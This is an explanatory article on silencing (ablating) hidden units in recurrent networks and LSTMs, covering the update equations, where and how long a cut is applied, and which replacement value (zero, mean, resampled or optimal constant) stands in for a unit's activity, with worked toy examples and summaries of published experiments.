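# Silencing Hidden Units in Recurrent and Sequential Networks

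## Hidden units in recurrent networks and what it means to silence one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time (a word, a sound sample, a number). At each step it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of the sequence so far, and feeds this state back in as an input at the next step. Each number is the activity of one hidden unit, and each unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, which training adjusts. Silencing, or ablating, a hidden unit means replacing its activity with another value, most often zero, while the network runs, without changing any weights. Comparing the network's performance before and after gives some idea of what the unit was doing.

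Silencing a hidden unit is fairly simple in a network without a loop, because each unit acts once per input and the effect passes forward to the output. A recurrent unit acts at every step, and its activity at one step feeds into the next. Most of the difficulties in the subject arise because silencing a recurrent unit therefore also changes what every unit, including the silenced one, receives at later steps.

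Transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel using attention, replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling for some years. Recurrence has since come back, largely because it needs less memory when a model is running. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of attention proper, according to Raschka (2026) in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Despite their name, the Kimi Delta Attention layers are recurrent. Each carries a state whose features fade at separately learned rates, as Raschka explains in *hybrid attention*. *M²RNN* (2026) uses seven recurrent layers for every attention layer, which it describes as common practice in production language models. Older recurrent designs can also be scaled up. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained adapted versions of two classic recurrent networks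 at 7 billion parameters. These predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size and as Mamba-2, a state-space model (a relative of the recurrent network whose update is linear in the old state).

### The update of a simple recurrent network

The simplest design, the Elman network, has one rule:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. The matrix $U$ holds the input weights, and $W$ holds the recurrent weights, which determine how the old state feeds into the new one. The bias vector $b$ shifts each unit up or down by a constant. The function $f$ acts on each entry separately and is commonly tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The initial state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. The notation matches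 *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025); *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) swaps $W$ and $U$.

A third matrix, $V$, turns the hidden state into an output, $y_t = g(V h_t)$. In a language model, $g$ is the softmax function, which converts a list of scores into probabilities over possible next words.

Written for a single unit $k$, the rule becomes

$$h_{t,k} = f\Big(\sum_j W_{kj}\, h_{t-1,j} + \sum_i U_{ki}\, x_{t,i} + b_k\Big)$$

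Row $k$ of $W$ and row $k$ of $U$ are the unit's incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are column $k$ of $W$, which reaches every unit at the next step (including itself, through $W_{kk}$), and column $k$ of $V$, which reaches the output at the current step. Jurafsky and Martin note that this complicates training, because any error at $h_t$ affects the current output and all later ones. Silencing a unit is complicated for the same reason, since changing its activity at one step can also change all of those outputs.

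### Three steps, one set of weights

Unrolling a network means writing the update out once for each step:

$$h_1 = f(W h_0 + U x_1 + b)$$
$$h_2 = f(W h_1 + U x_2 + b)$$
$$h_3 = f(W h_2 + U x_3 + b)$$

$W$, $U$ and $b$ carry no step number, unlike the states and inputs, because the network applies the same weights at every step. A longer sequence therefore needs no extra parameters, as *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out.

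Unit 7, for example, appears three times, as $h_{1,7}$, $h_{2,7}$ and $h_{3,7}$, and the same row of weights produces all three values. In an ordinary three-layer network, these would be three different units, and an experimenter could silence only the middle one. Silencing "unit 7" for the whole run in the recurrent network takes three interventions, one at each time step.

Their effects also travel. Suppose someone nudges unit $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ at step 1 and then leaves it alone. Write $a_t$ for the sum inside $f$ at step $t$, and $f'$ for the slope of $f$. At step 2 each unit $j$ shifts by about $f'(a_{2,j})\,W_{jk}\,\delta$. At step 3 each unit $i$ shifts by about

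$$f'(a_{3,i}) \sum_j W_{ij}\, f'(a_{2,j})\, W_{jk}\, \delta$$

Overriding one unit at one step can change the whole state at later steps. If the override stays on throughout, the state at step 3 reflects the override at step 3, the override at step 2 after one pass through the recurrent weights, and the override at step 1 after two passes. From step 2 onward, the unit's inputs also differ from those in the intact run, so the override replaces a different value from the one the unit had in that run.

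How far such effects reach depends on the weights. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, inputs at the first step can influence outputs hundreds or thousands of steps later. But each further step multiplies the change by $W$ and by the slope of $f$ again, so the change dies out quickly if those products are small. Jurafsky and Martin report that in practice the information in a simple network's hidden state tends to be fairly local, dominated by recent items.

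### The LSTM and its cell state

That short memory is the problem that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, set out to fix. Jurafsky and Martin trace part of the trouble to the hidden state having two jobs at once, supplying what the current output needs and preserving what later outputs will need. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gives the second job to a separate vector, the cell state $c_t$. In the standard form, which PyTorch's *LSTM* page documents for users of that programming library, the update runs as follows (with the library's two bias terms merged into one):

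$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This lets $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ act as valves, usually called gates. (The gate $f_t$ is unrelated to the function $f$ of the simple network.) The vector $g_t$, called the candidate, is new content that the unit might store. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content appears in $h_t$. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins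 added it after noticing that on an endless input stream the internal state could grow without limit until the network broke down.

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) studied how an LSTM produces the right verb form when another noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the cars greets". A single unit could carry the subject's number to the verb. At "boy", its forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell, while its input gate rises to 1 and writes "singular". Over "near the cars", the input gate stays at 0, so the plural is not written to the cell, and the forget gate stays at 1, so the stored value persists. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. Lakretz and colleagues found two units that behave almost exactly like this, except that the input gate stays slightly open for a step after the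 subject.

The forget gate has to be very close to 1 for a stored value to last many steps. At 0.99, about 82% of the value is left after twenty steps, compared with about 12% at 0.9.

An LSTM unit thus carries two numbers from step to step, its cell value $c_t$ and its output $h_t$. The cell value passes to the next step through the unit's own forget gate, without going through a weight matrix, and other units receive only $h_t$ directly. When the output gate is closed, $h_t$ can be near zero while the cell holds a large value that will matter ten words later, so a unit that looks inactive may be storing something. Names for these values vary. In PyTorch, "hidden state" means only $h_t$, and $c_t$ is the cell state, which is the clearer usage. Jurafsky and Martin call $c_t$ the context. Danieli and colleagues treat the two vectors stacked together as the hidden state, which is reasonable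 because both take part in the recurrence.

An LSTM unit also has more incoming weights than a simple recurrent unit, since it has a row in each of four pairs of matrices. In the model that Lakretz and colleagues studied, each layer has 650 units and 650 inputs, so each unit has 4 × (650 + 650) = 5,200 incoming weights, excluding biases.

### Finding out what a unit does, and taking it out

People silence units either to understand a network or to find the units that matter least and remove them. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, proposed computing how relevant each unit is to a network's performance for both purposes.

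Silencing units to understand a network is modeled on the lesion study. DeepMind (2018) said its experiments on deleting neurons were inspired by decades of neuroscience research on the impact of damage. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a component is necessary for the observed behavior. Lakretz and colleagues tested this for every unit in their LSTM by fixing the activity of one at a time to zero and testing the model on subject-verb agreement. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) silence larger parts of a recurrent network. They zero part of its state at every timestep and measure accuracy on each task the network has learned. The part can be a set of whole units or a set of directions that cut across many units, and in some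 networks only such directions separate one task from another.

Intervening on a network can reveal parts of its mechanism that observation cannot. A recurrent network unrolled for ten steps is a loop-free network that gives the same answers over those ten steps, so the answers alone cannot show whether there is a loop. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with a recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a loop-free chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at the response delay can tell the two apart. Recording one interior unit does so quickly, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But when several units go unrecorded, recordings of any length can still leave part of the mechanism undetermined, and a single intervention on an unrecorded unit settles it. These are small systems built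 to make the point, and a real network need not be so perfectly ambiguous. Still, every recurrent network has a loop-free counterpart that gives the same answers over any fixed number of steps.

The other aim is to remove the unit, which requires knowing only that the network works without it, not what the unit did. Permanently deleting a unit and its weights is called pruning. The network is often retrained afterward, which lets the remaining units take over what the deleted unit did. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) considers pruning as a way to turn a broad network into a smaller one that does only a few things. It finds that this is hard because what the network has learned does not line up neatly with the parts that can be removed.

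Someone looking for a unit's function hopes that silencing it will cause a sharp, specific failure, while someone shrinking a network hopes for no failure at all. If accuracy holds steady when a unit is silenced, the pruner can remove it. The investigator learns much less, because the unit may do nothing, may do something that another unit duplicates, or may do something the test missed. Recovery after retraining is even less useful to the investigator, because it shows that the task does not need the unit but gives little evidence of whether the original network was using it.

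### A two-unit network that is always right

It helps to have a network small enough to work through by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that ARC offers as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely. One family takes in a sequence of numbers and gives the position of the second-largest. The smallest member takes two numbers, so it simply has to point to the smaller one. It has two hidden units, ReLU as its function, and no biases. After analysing the trained version, ARC wrote down a version by hand:

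$$U = \begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

ARC counts inputs from zero, so $x_0$ enters at the first step and $x_1$ at the second. The old state is zero at the first step, which leaves only the input:

$$h_1 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)\big)$$

Unit 1 holds $x_0$ if it is positive, and unit 2 holds its size if it is negative. Between them they have kept the number exactly, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$ for any $z$. At the second step unit 1 receives

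$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0) + x_1 = x_1 - x_0$$

and unit 2 receives the same thing with the signs reversed. The final state is therefore

$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)\big)$$

Multiplying by $V$ gives a score of $x_1 - x_0$ for position 0 and $x_0 - x_1$ for position 1. If $x_1$ is the larger number, position 0 has the positive score and wins, and position 0 is indeed where the smaller number sits. If $x_0$ is larger, position 1 wins. Only an exact tie leaves the scores level, and then there is no right answer to miss. Four runs with actual numbers:

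| Inputs $(x_0, x_1)$ | State after step 1 | State after step 2 | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | position 0 |
| (5, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | position 1 |
| (−1, −4) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) | position 1 |
| (−4, −1) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | position 0 |

Unit 1 uses the same weights at each step but computes different things. After the first step, it holds the positive part of $x_0$. After the second, it holds the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$. So even in a network with ten weights, describing what unit 1 does requires specifying the time step.

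The trained version is slightly worse than the hand-built one, making an error on about one in 13,000 random inputs. After rescaling, its input weights are also +1 and −1, but each unit's recurrent weight to itself is between −1 and 0, and the weights between the two units are 1 or more. Perfect accuracy requires terms to cancel exactly. Training made the crucial pair of coefficients equal only to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can err when inputs are nearly tied.

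Reading the weights directly soon stops working as networks grow. ARC's network for ten numbers has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the units do from their weights, including one that keeps a running maximum of all but the latest input. Most of the other eleven have connections too dense to interpret this way.

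## Where the cut is made and how long it lasts

An experimenter can silence a recurrent unit by blocking its route to the output, its route to the next time step, or both. The block can last for the whole sequence or for a few steps. In one of the experiments below, the result depended heavily on which route the experimenters blocked and very little on which units they silenced.

### What each cut leaves running

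Readout-only silencing is the mildest cut because it blocks only the unit's connection to the readout. In the simple network, this means computing the output from a copy of $h_t$ with entry $k$ set to zero, while the true $h_t$ feeds the next step. Setting column $k$ of $V$ to zero has the same effect. Every hidden state, including the activity of unit $k$, then matches the intact run. The output at each step lacks only unit $k$'s direct contribution at that step, so the effect does not build up over time.

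The match with the intact run no longer holds if the output affects later inputs, as when a language model receives the words it has just produced as input. It also holds only for the unit's own layer. In a network with several recurrent layers, the lower layer's output goes to the layer above, which has its own recurrence, so hiding a lower unit from that layer can change everything the upper layer does afterward.

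When unit $k$ in a recurrent network is silenced, its zero activity feeds into the next step. Each unit $j$ therefore loses the term $W_{jk}h_{t,k}$ from its input, and the change spreads through later steps. Silencing also erases what the unit held from earlier steps, because a simple recurrent unit carries nothing forward except its activity. The unit can become active again as soon as the silencing ends, but any information that only it had stored is lost.

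An experimenter can also cut weights instead of activity. Zeroing all of a unit's outgoing weights, in both $W$ and $V$, has the same effect on the rest of the network as holding the unit at zero throughout. Zeroing only the incoming weights does not, because the bias remains. The unit then stays at $f(b_k)$ and adds a constant amount to the other units' inputs at every step.

In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023) silenced units by cutting all their connections with the inputs, the other recurrent units and the output. Their network of 50 units simulated a task in which people look for a faint target on the left or right, shortly after a cue on one side. They grouped the units by how their activity changed over a trial and disabled one group at a time. Without a group of 20 units that stayed active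 after the target, the network detected fewer targets. Without a group of 11 units that responded early, it failed specifically on targets on the side opposite the cue, unless the target was very strong.

Liu and colleagues compared the damaged networks with the intact one, not with networks missing 11 random units. Still, random damage would not obviously impair performance on one kind of trial and not the other. The experiment cannot show when the 11 units matter, because the weights were absent for the whole trial. The failure could have begun at the cue, at the target or in between.

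### The cell state behind an LSTM's output

Zeroing an LSTM unit's output does not erase its cell state, because the previous output affects the cell's update only through the gates and the candidate. While an experimenter holds $h_{t,k}$ at zero, the cell continues to store and discard information.

A cell that holds the value 2, with its forget gate at 0.99, its input gate at 0 and its output gate at 1, outputs tanh(2), or about 0.96. If an experimenter zeroes only the output for ten steps, the cell decays to about 1.81, as it would have anyway, and the output returns to about 0.95 at the next step. If the experimenter also zeroes the cell, its first value after the cut is only what the input gate lets in, $i_{t,k}\,g_{t,k}$. With the input gate closed, that value is zero, and the unit stays silent until new content arrives.

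The example holds the gates fixed, but in a real network they depend on the whole layer's outputs at the previous step. Silencing a unit removes its contribution to those outputs, and the other units' outputs soon change too. If the unit's own output helps keep its forget gate near 1, silencing it may let the cell's stored value decay. The memory that returns when the silencing ends may therefore differ from the one in the intact run.

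An output-only cut could be misleading for the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found. In the idealized version, the cell carries "singular" across "near the cars" while the output gate is closed. The output is already near zero during those three words, so zeroing it would change almost nothing, and the verb would still be correct. Zeroing the cell during the same words would erase the subject's number. An experimenter who zeroed only the output might therefore conclude that the unit doesn't help carry the number to the verb.

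Zeroing the cell before the network computes the output also zeroes the output, because $\tanh(0)\cdot o_{t,k} = 0$. If the cell is zeroed after that point, one more output gets through.

### Lesioned and silenced agents

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared a cut that enters the recurrence with one that only hides units from later layers. Their question came from neuroscience, where some cells, called time cells, fire at a particular moment in an interval, and others, called ramping cells, grow steadily more or less active as the interval passes. Both carry information about elapsed time, but silencing only these cells to see whether timing suffers is hard in an animal and easy in an artificial network.

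Lin and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In the timing task, the agent received two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, with a 20-step gap between them, and had to indicate which was longer. In the memory task, it received one of two stimuli, waited 40 steps and then had to choose the one it had not received. Fifty agents learned each task from different random starting points. Each had an LSTM layer of 128 units, followed by an ordinary layer of 128 units and two outputs: a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and an estimate of future reward.

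Once the agents were right more than 90% of the time, Lin and colleagues froze the weights, recorded 5,000 episodes and sorted the LSTM units by criteria from animal research. A ramping cell's average activity had to fit a straight line with a correlation of at least 0.9. A time cell's activity had to carry significantly more information about elapsed time than shuffled versions of that activity. Both types also had to behave consistently across trials, and a unit could qualify as both.

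They then applied two cuts. The first, which they call lesioning, is recurrent silencing that includes the cell. It sets a unit's hidden state and cell state to zero at every step. The second, which they call silencing, is readout-only. The LSTM layer runs as normal at each step, but the layers that select the action receive only a copy of its activity in which the chosen units are set to zero.

Lin and colleagues first silenced 5 units, then increased the number by 5 at a time to 125 of the 128. They drew the units from the time cells, from the ramping cells, or at random from the whole layer. They repeated the draw 50 times for each agent and cell type, so that a few unusually important units could not determine the outcome, and measured the percentage of correct responses over 100 trials.

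Lesioning lowered performance in both tasks, and lesioning more units lowered it further, until the agents were near chance. Lesioning time cells, ramping cells or random units caused equivalent drops. Readout-only silencing also had similar effects across the three groups, but performance dropped only when many more units were silenced.

The layers that select the action can therefore work without the direct output of many units, provided those units remain part of the recurrence. Lin and colleagues conclude that time and ramping cells contribute largely by sustaining the network's dynamics, the changing pattern of activity from which the later layers compute the policy. If those layers obtained elapsed time directly from a few time cells, hiding the time cells should have done more damage than hiding random units.

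A control task supports this interpretation. The agents received the same stimuli as in the memory task, but the correct choice after the delay was always "left", so they had nothing to remember. Their performance stayed largely intact after lesioning, so the drops in the other tasks were not just a general effect of removing units.

Other results also suggest that the units' activity can contain information about time that doesn't guide the agents' choices. In the timing task, a simple decoder estimated elapsed time from this activity as accurately on trials the agents got wrong as on trials they got right. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell.

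The equal drops for the three groups are weaker evidence than they may seem. A much larger share of the units qualified as time or ramping cells than in animal recordings, so the random draws must have included many of them. When a pool ran out, Lin and colleagues filled the group with other units, and with 125 of the 128 units lesioned, the three groups were nearly the same. The contrast between the two cuts does not have this problem, but lesioning zeroes the hidden state and the cell state together. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from the input that other units no longer receive, and some from the erased memory. Zeroing the hidden state within the recurrence while leaving the cell state alone would help separate the two effects.

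### The two-unit network, cut at different steps

ARC's hand-built network, which always outputs the position of the smaller of two numbers, is small enough that we can calculate the effect of each cut exactly. Suppose that $x_0$ and $x_1$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and that a tie between the scores counts as an answer of position 1 (the second).

Start by holding unit 2 at zero at the first step only. A negative $x_0$ then leaves no trace, and the network continues as if $x_0$ had been zero. Writing $m$ for the larger of $x_0$ and 0, the final state is

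$$h_2 = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - m),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(m - x_1)\big)$$

and the scores are $x_1 - m$ for position 0 and $m - x_1$ for position 1. The network answers position 0 when $x_1 > m$, whereas the right answer is position 0 when $x_1 > x_0$. These conditions disagree only when $x_0 < x_1 \le 0$. Both numbers are negative a quarter of the time, and in half of those cases $x_1$ is the larger, so the network errs on one input pair in eight. Its accuracy is 87.5%. The pair (−4, −1) is one of the failures: the state goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), the scores are −1 and 1, and the network picks position 1, where the larger number sits.

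Holding unit 2 at zero at both steps makes the final state $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - m),\ 0)$. Position 0 still has the higher score when $x_1 > m$. Otherwise both scores are zero, and the tie goes to position 1. The answers are the same as before on every input, so the accuracy is again 87.5%.

If unit 2 is silenced only at the last step, it has already stored a negative $x_0$ and passed it on. The final state is $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0),\ 0)$. If $x_1$ is larger, the network picks position 0. If $x_0$ is larger, the scores tie at zero and the tie rule gives position 1. Both answers are correct, so accuracy is 100%. Since no step follows, this cut is the same as readout-only silencing.

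The perfect score depends on the tie rule, however. Here is the accuracy under other rules:

| Unit 2 held at zero | Ties go to position 1 | Ties go to a coin flip | Ties go to position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Last step only | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Both steps | 87.5% | 68.75% | 50% |

Losing the memory of a negative $x_0$ makes one in eight answers wrong under any tie-breaking rule. Silencing unit 2 at the readout makes between none and half of the answers wrong, depending on the rule. At the last step, unit 2 puts position 1 ahead when $x_0$ is larger, and a rule that favors position 1 gives the same result without it. That rule does not compensate for the loss of unit 1. With unit 1 set to zero at the last step, position 1 wins or ties every time, and accuracy falls to 50%.

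### Cuts limited to one phase of a trial

In a larger network, the natural length for a cut is one phase of the task, such as hearing a sound or remembering it. Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) used cuts of this length in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*. They trained mice to listen to two tones, each high or low and followed by a one-second pause, and then to lick a spout if the tones matched. In recordings from the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, they found several groups of neurons with different patterns of activity. One group's activity differed between high and low tones while they played. Another group's activity carried information about the first tone during the first pause and about the coming lick during the second.

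Osako and colleagues then trained 20 recurrent networks of 450 units each to do the task while 389 of the units reproduced the recorded activity of these two groups. They set one group at a time to zero in one of five windows: a short stretch before the first tone, the period around each tone, and the last half second of each pause. Each step represented 20 milliseconds, so cuts lasted 20 steps (400 milliseconds) around a tone and 25 steps (500 milliseconds) in a pause.

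Silencing the stimulus group impaired performance when done during the tones but not during the pauses, and the reverse was true for the memory group. Silencing either group for the whole trial could have shown that it matters, but not when. One group had 312 units and the other had 77 (the paper's methods and a figure caption disagree about which is which). Size alone cannot explain the result, because silencing the larger group would be expected to do more damage during both tones and pauses.

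Surprisingly, silencing the memory group during the second tone did not hurt performance. The units in these networks have no separate memory cell, so zeroing a unit erases what it held. This cut should therefore erase the group's record of the first tone just when the network has to compare the two. Other units must also have carried the first tone's identity by then, though the memory group still seems to be needed to carry it through the pause.

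Osako and colleagues also made a narrower cut, setting only the weights from the stimulus group to the memory group to zero for a limited time. Doing this during the tones impaired performance, which they take as evidence that the stimulus group passes information to the memory group while a tone is sounding. But silencing the memory group during the tones should also block that transfer, and it did not impair performance, so neither test settles the matter. Perhaps a memory group that restarts from zero can still pick up the trace left in the stimulus group, while one that has kept running without its usual input ends up in a state that later input does not correct.

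In the mice themselves, Osako and colleagues used light to suppress excitatory neurons for 0.3 seconds at one of six points in a trial. The light affected a whole area in which the groups are intermixed, so it could not target one group. Suppressing the prefrontal area lowered accuracy at nearly every point. This is expected if the area contains both groups, but it does not test whether each group matters only in its own phase.

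Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, compared the effects of silencing equal-sized groups of units. The networks received a sample pattern of moving dots and, after a delay, a test pattern, and had to indicate whether the two belonged to the same category. Of 50 networks, 41 learned the task. Each had 100 units in two modules, one receiving the input and the other producing the response. Zhou and colleagues ranked the response module's units by how much their reaction to the test pattern depended on the preceding sample. They then silenced either the top or the bottom half, during the test period only, in degrees from slight to complete. Silencing the top half did more damage at every level, although the two halves had similar average activity.

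The result was very similar when they left out the units that connect directly to the output. The remaining units can affect the response only through other units, so the damage in this version must have traveled through the recurrent connections. Zhou and colleagues also weakened the connections from the response module back to the input module during the test period. In 17 of the 41 networks, this changed how strongly the input module's activity distinguished matches from nonmatches, and weakening the connections more had a larger effect. In those networks, part of the input module's signal came from the response module.

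Waiting until the test period to silence units lets the network take in and store the sample undisturbed, but it does not isolate the comparison between sample and test. The units in the top half also carried more information about the remembered sample, so silencing them then removes part of the memory along with part of the comparison.

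## What value takes the place of the unit's activity

Most of the experiments so far silenced units by setting them to zero, which is simple but not always neutral. If a ReLU unit's activation is usually near 0.8, zero is about as far from its usual value as 1.6 is.

### Five replacements

Suppose an experimenter has recorded the intact network on $N$ sequences of $T$ steps each. Write $h^{(s)}_{t,k}$ for the activity of unit $k$ at step $t$ of sequence $s$. These are the common replacements:

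| Replacement | Value | How well does the network do if... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | the unit contributes nothing? |
| Overall mean | $\mu_k = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s,t} h^{(s)}_{t,k}$ | the unit stays at its usual level and never varies? |
| Step mean | $\mu_{t,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} h^{(s)}_{t,k}$ | the unit follows the same average course in every sequence? |
| Resampled value | $h^{(s')}_{t,k}$, with $s'$ another sequence drawn at random | the unit's activity is realistic but unrelated to the current input? |
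| Optimal constant | $a^*_k$, the constant with the lowest expected loss | the unit supplies no information and misleads as little as possible? |

The first three are easier to compare if we split the unit's activity into parts:

$$h^{(s)}_{t,k} = \mu_k + (\mu_{t,k} - \mu_k) + (h^{(s)}_{t,k} - \mu_{t,k})$$

The parts are the unit's usual level, its average course over time, and whatever is particular to this sequence. Zero removes all of them. The overall mean keeps the level, and the step mean keeps both the level and the course. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes a similar split for the attention heads of transformers, into a reference mean and the variation around it. (Adding a constant to the activity, instead of replacing it, would leave the variation in place.)

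The choice between the step mean and the overall mean matters for ramping cells like those Lin and colleagues studied. If a unit rises in the same way in every sequence, the step mean reproduces the rise. The network could then keep perfect time, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the unit has nothing to do with timing. The overall mean removes the rise and would reveal the unit's role. For a unit that stores something about the input, the step mean is more precise because it removes the stored content but keeps the typical time course. However, it requires sequences that line up. Step 5 is the same point in the task in every timing trial, but in ordinary text it may be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next.

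With resampling, the experimenter must also choose between copying the unit's whole time course from one other sequence and taking each step's value from a newly drawn sequence. Copying the whole time course preserves the unit's normal changes from step to step, while drawing a new sequence each time gives values that are individually typical but may change between steps in ways the unit's activity never does.

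The replacements also differ in how much they change the unit's activity. If the activity has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2$ when it is replaced with the mean, $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ with zero, and $2\sigma^2$ with a resampled value. A resampled value is therefore typically about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the true one as the mean is. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives this as the reason resampling did more damage than the ordinary ablation in an image-recognition network. The damage from resampling was significantly greater in seven of the network's 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

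### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm: deletion, where the network loses the unit's information about the input, and spoofing, where the new value gives the network false information. Suppose a network relies on one component to choose between two labels. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each. If the component instead takes its value from an input with the other label, the network assigns 100% to the wrong label.

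Spoofing can also put the network into a state that no training input produced. A tanh unit that is always near −0.9 or 0.9 may have a mean of zero, a value it never takes. Even a value that is ordinary for the unit can be unusual in combination with the other units' current values. The network was never trained to behave sensibly in such states.

In a recurrent network, the error from an unusual replacement value carries into later steps and can build up. Suppose another unit keeps 90% of its value from each step to the next, and the replacement adds 0.2 too much to its input at every step. The error is 0.2 after one step and 0.38 after two, and it approaches 2. If the replacement is the silenced unit's mean, the errors can differ in sign from step to step and partly cancel. This is a reason to prefer the mean to zero for a unit whose usual level is far from zero. The errors won't cancel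 if the silenced unit would have held one value for the whole sequence, as a memory unit may.

In an LSTM, a wrong value at even a single time step can have a lasting effect, because it can close another unit's forget gate and erase what that unit's cell stored.

Step means and resampled values only partly avoid a mismatch between the replaced unit and the rest of the network. The experimenter records these values in intact runs, but the first replacement changes the other units' states from then on, so even well-chosen values no longer match them.

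Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, is to use the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact network's output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen independently of the input has a lower expected loss than $a^*$. If $g(a)$ is the expected loss at constant $a$, a randomly drawn replacement has an expected loss equal to the average of $g$ over the draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Since $a^*$ also contains no information about the input, any damage that zero, the mean or resampling causes beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

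Li and Janson found that this extra damage was large in GPT-2 small, an early transformer. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zeroing came from the misleading value.

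Finding the constant takes some training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves. In a recurrent network, the experimenter must also choose between one constant for the whole sequence and one for each step. A single constant is simpler, but the guarantee then covers only replacements that keep the same value at every step, so using a separate mean for each step could do better.

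The optimal constant also depends on the test examples. If most of the test sentences have singular subjects, the best constant for a number unit may be one that means "singular". The network would then do well without the unit, and the unit would look less important than it is.

### Zero against the mean

In an early comparison, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) held units at either zero or their mean activity in image classifiers without recurrence, including convolutional networks. The mean did more damage, so they used zero in the rest of their experiments. This may be because their networks used ReLU. A ReLU unit often outputs exactly zero, so later layers often receive that value from it, but they may seldom receive the mean.

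In language models, replacing a unit's activity with zero or the mean often gives similar results. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied seven transformers in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences, then silenced those units. Across phenomena, the damage from using zero correlated with the damage from using the mean at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

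In the five models with near-perfect correlations, the mean was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 in size, so setting a unit to the mean was almost the same as setting it to zero. GPT-2 XL is a better test because its means are often far from zero, and there the choice between zero and the mean mattered. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single mean for every silenced unit, averaged over all units in all layers at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the correct sentences. This value could be far from a particular unit's own mean.

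The choice of value also affected the control, in which random units were silenced. Replacing the selected units' activity with zero lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, and replacing it with the mean lowered accuracy by 7.88%. For random units, the drop was 1.68% with zero but 5.82% with the mean. The gap between selected and random units, which is the evidence that the selected ones are special, was therefore about 5.9 points with zero but only 2.1 with the mean.

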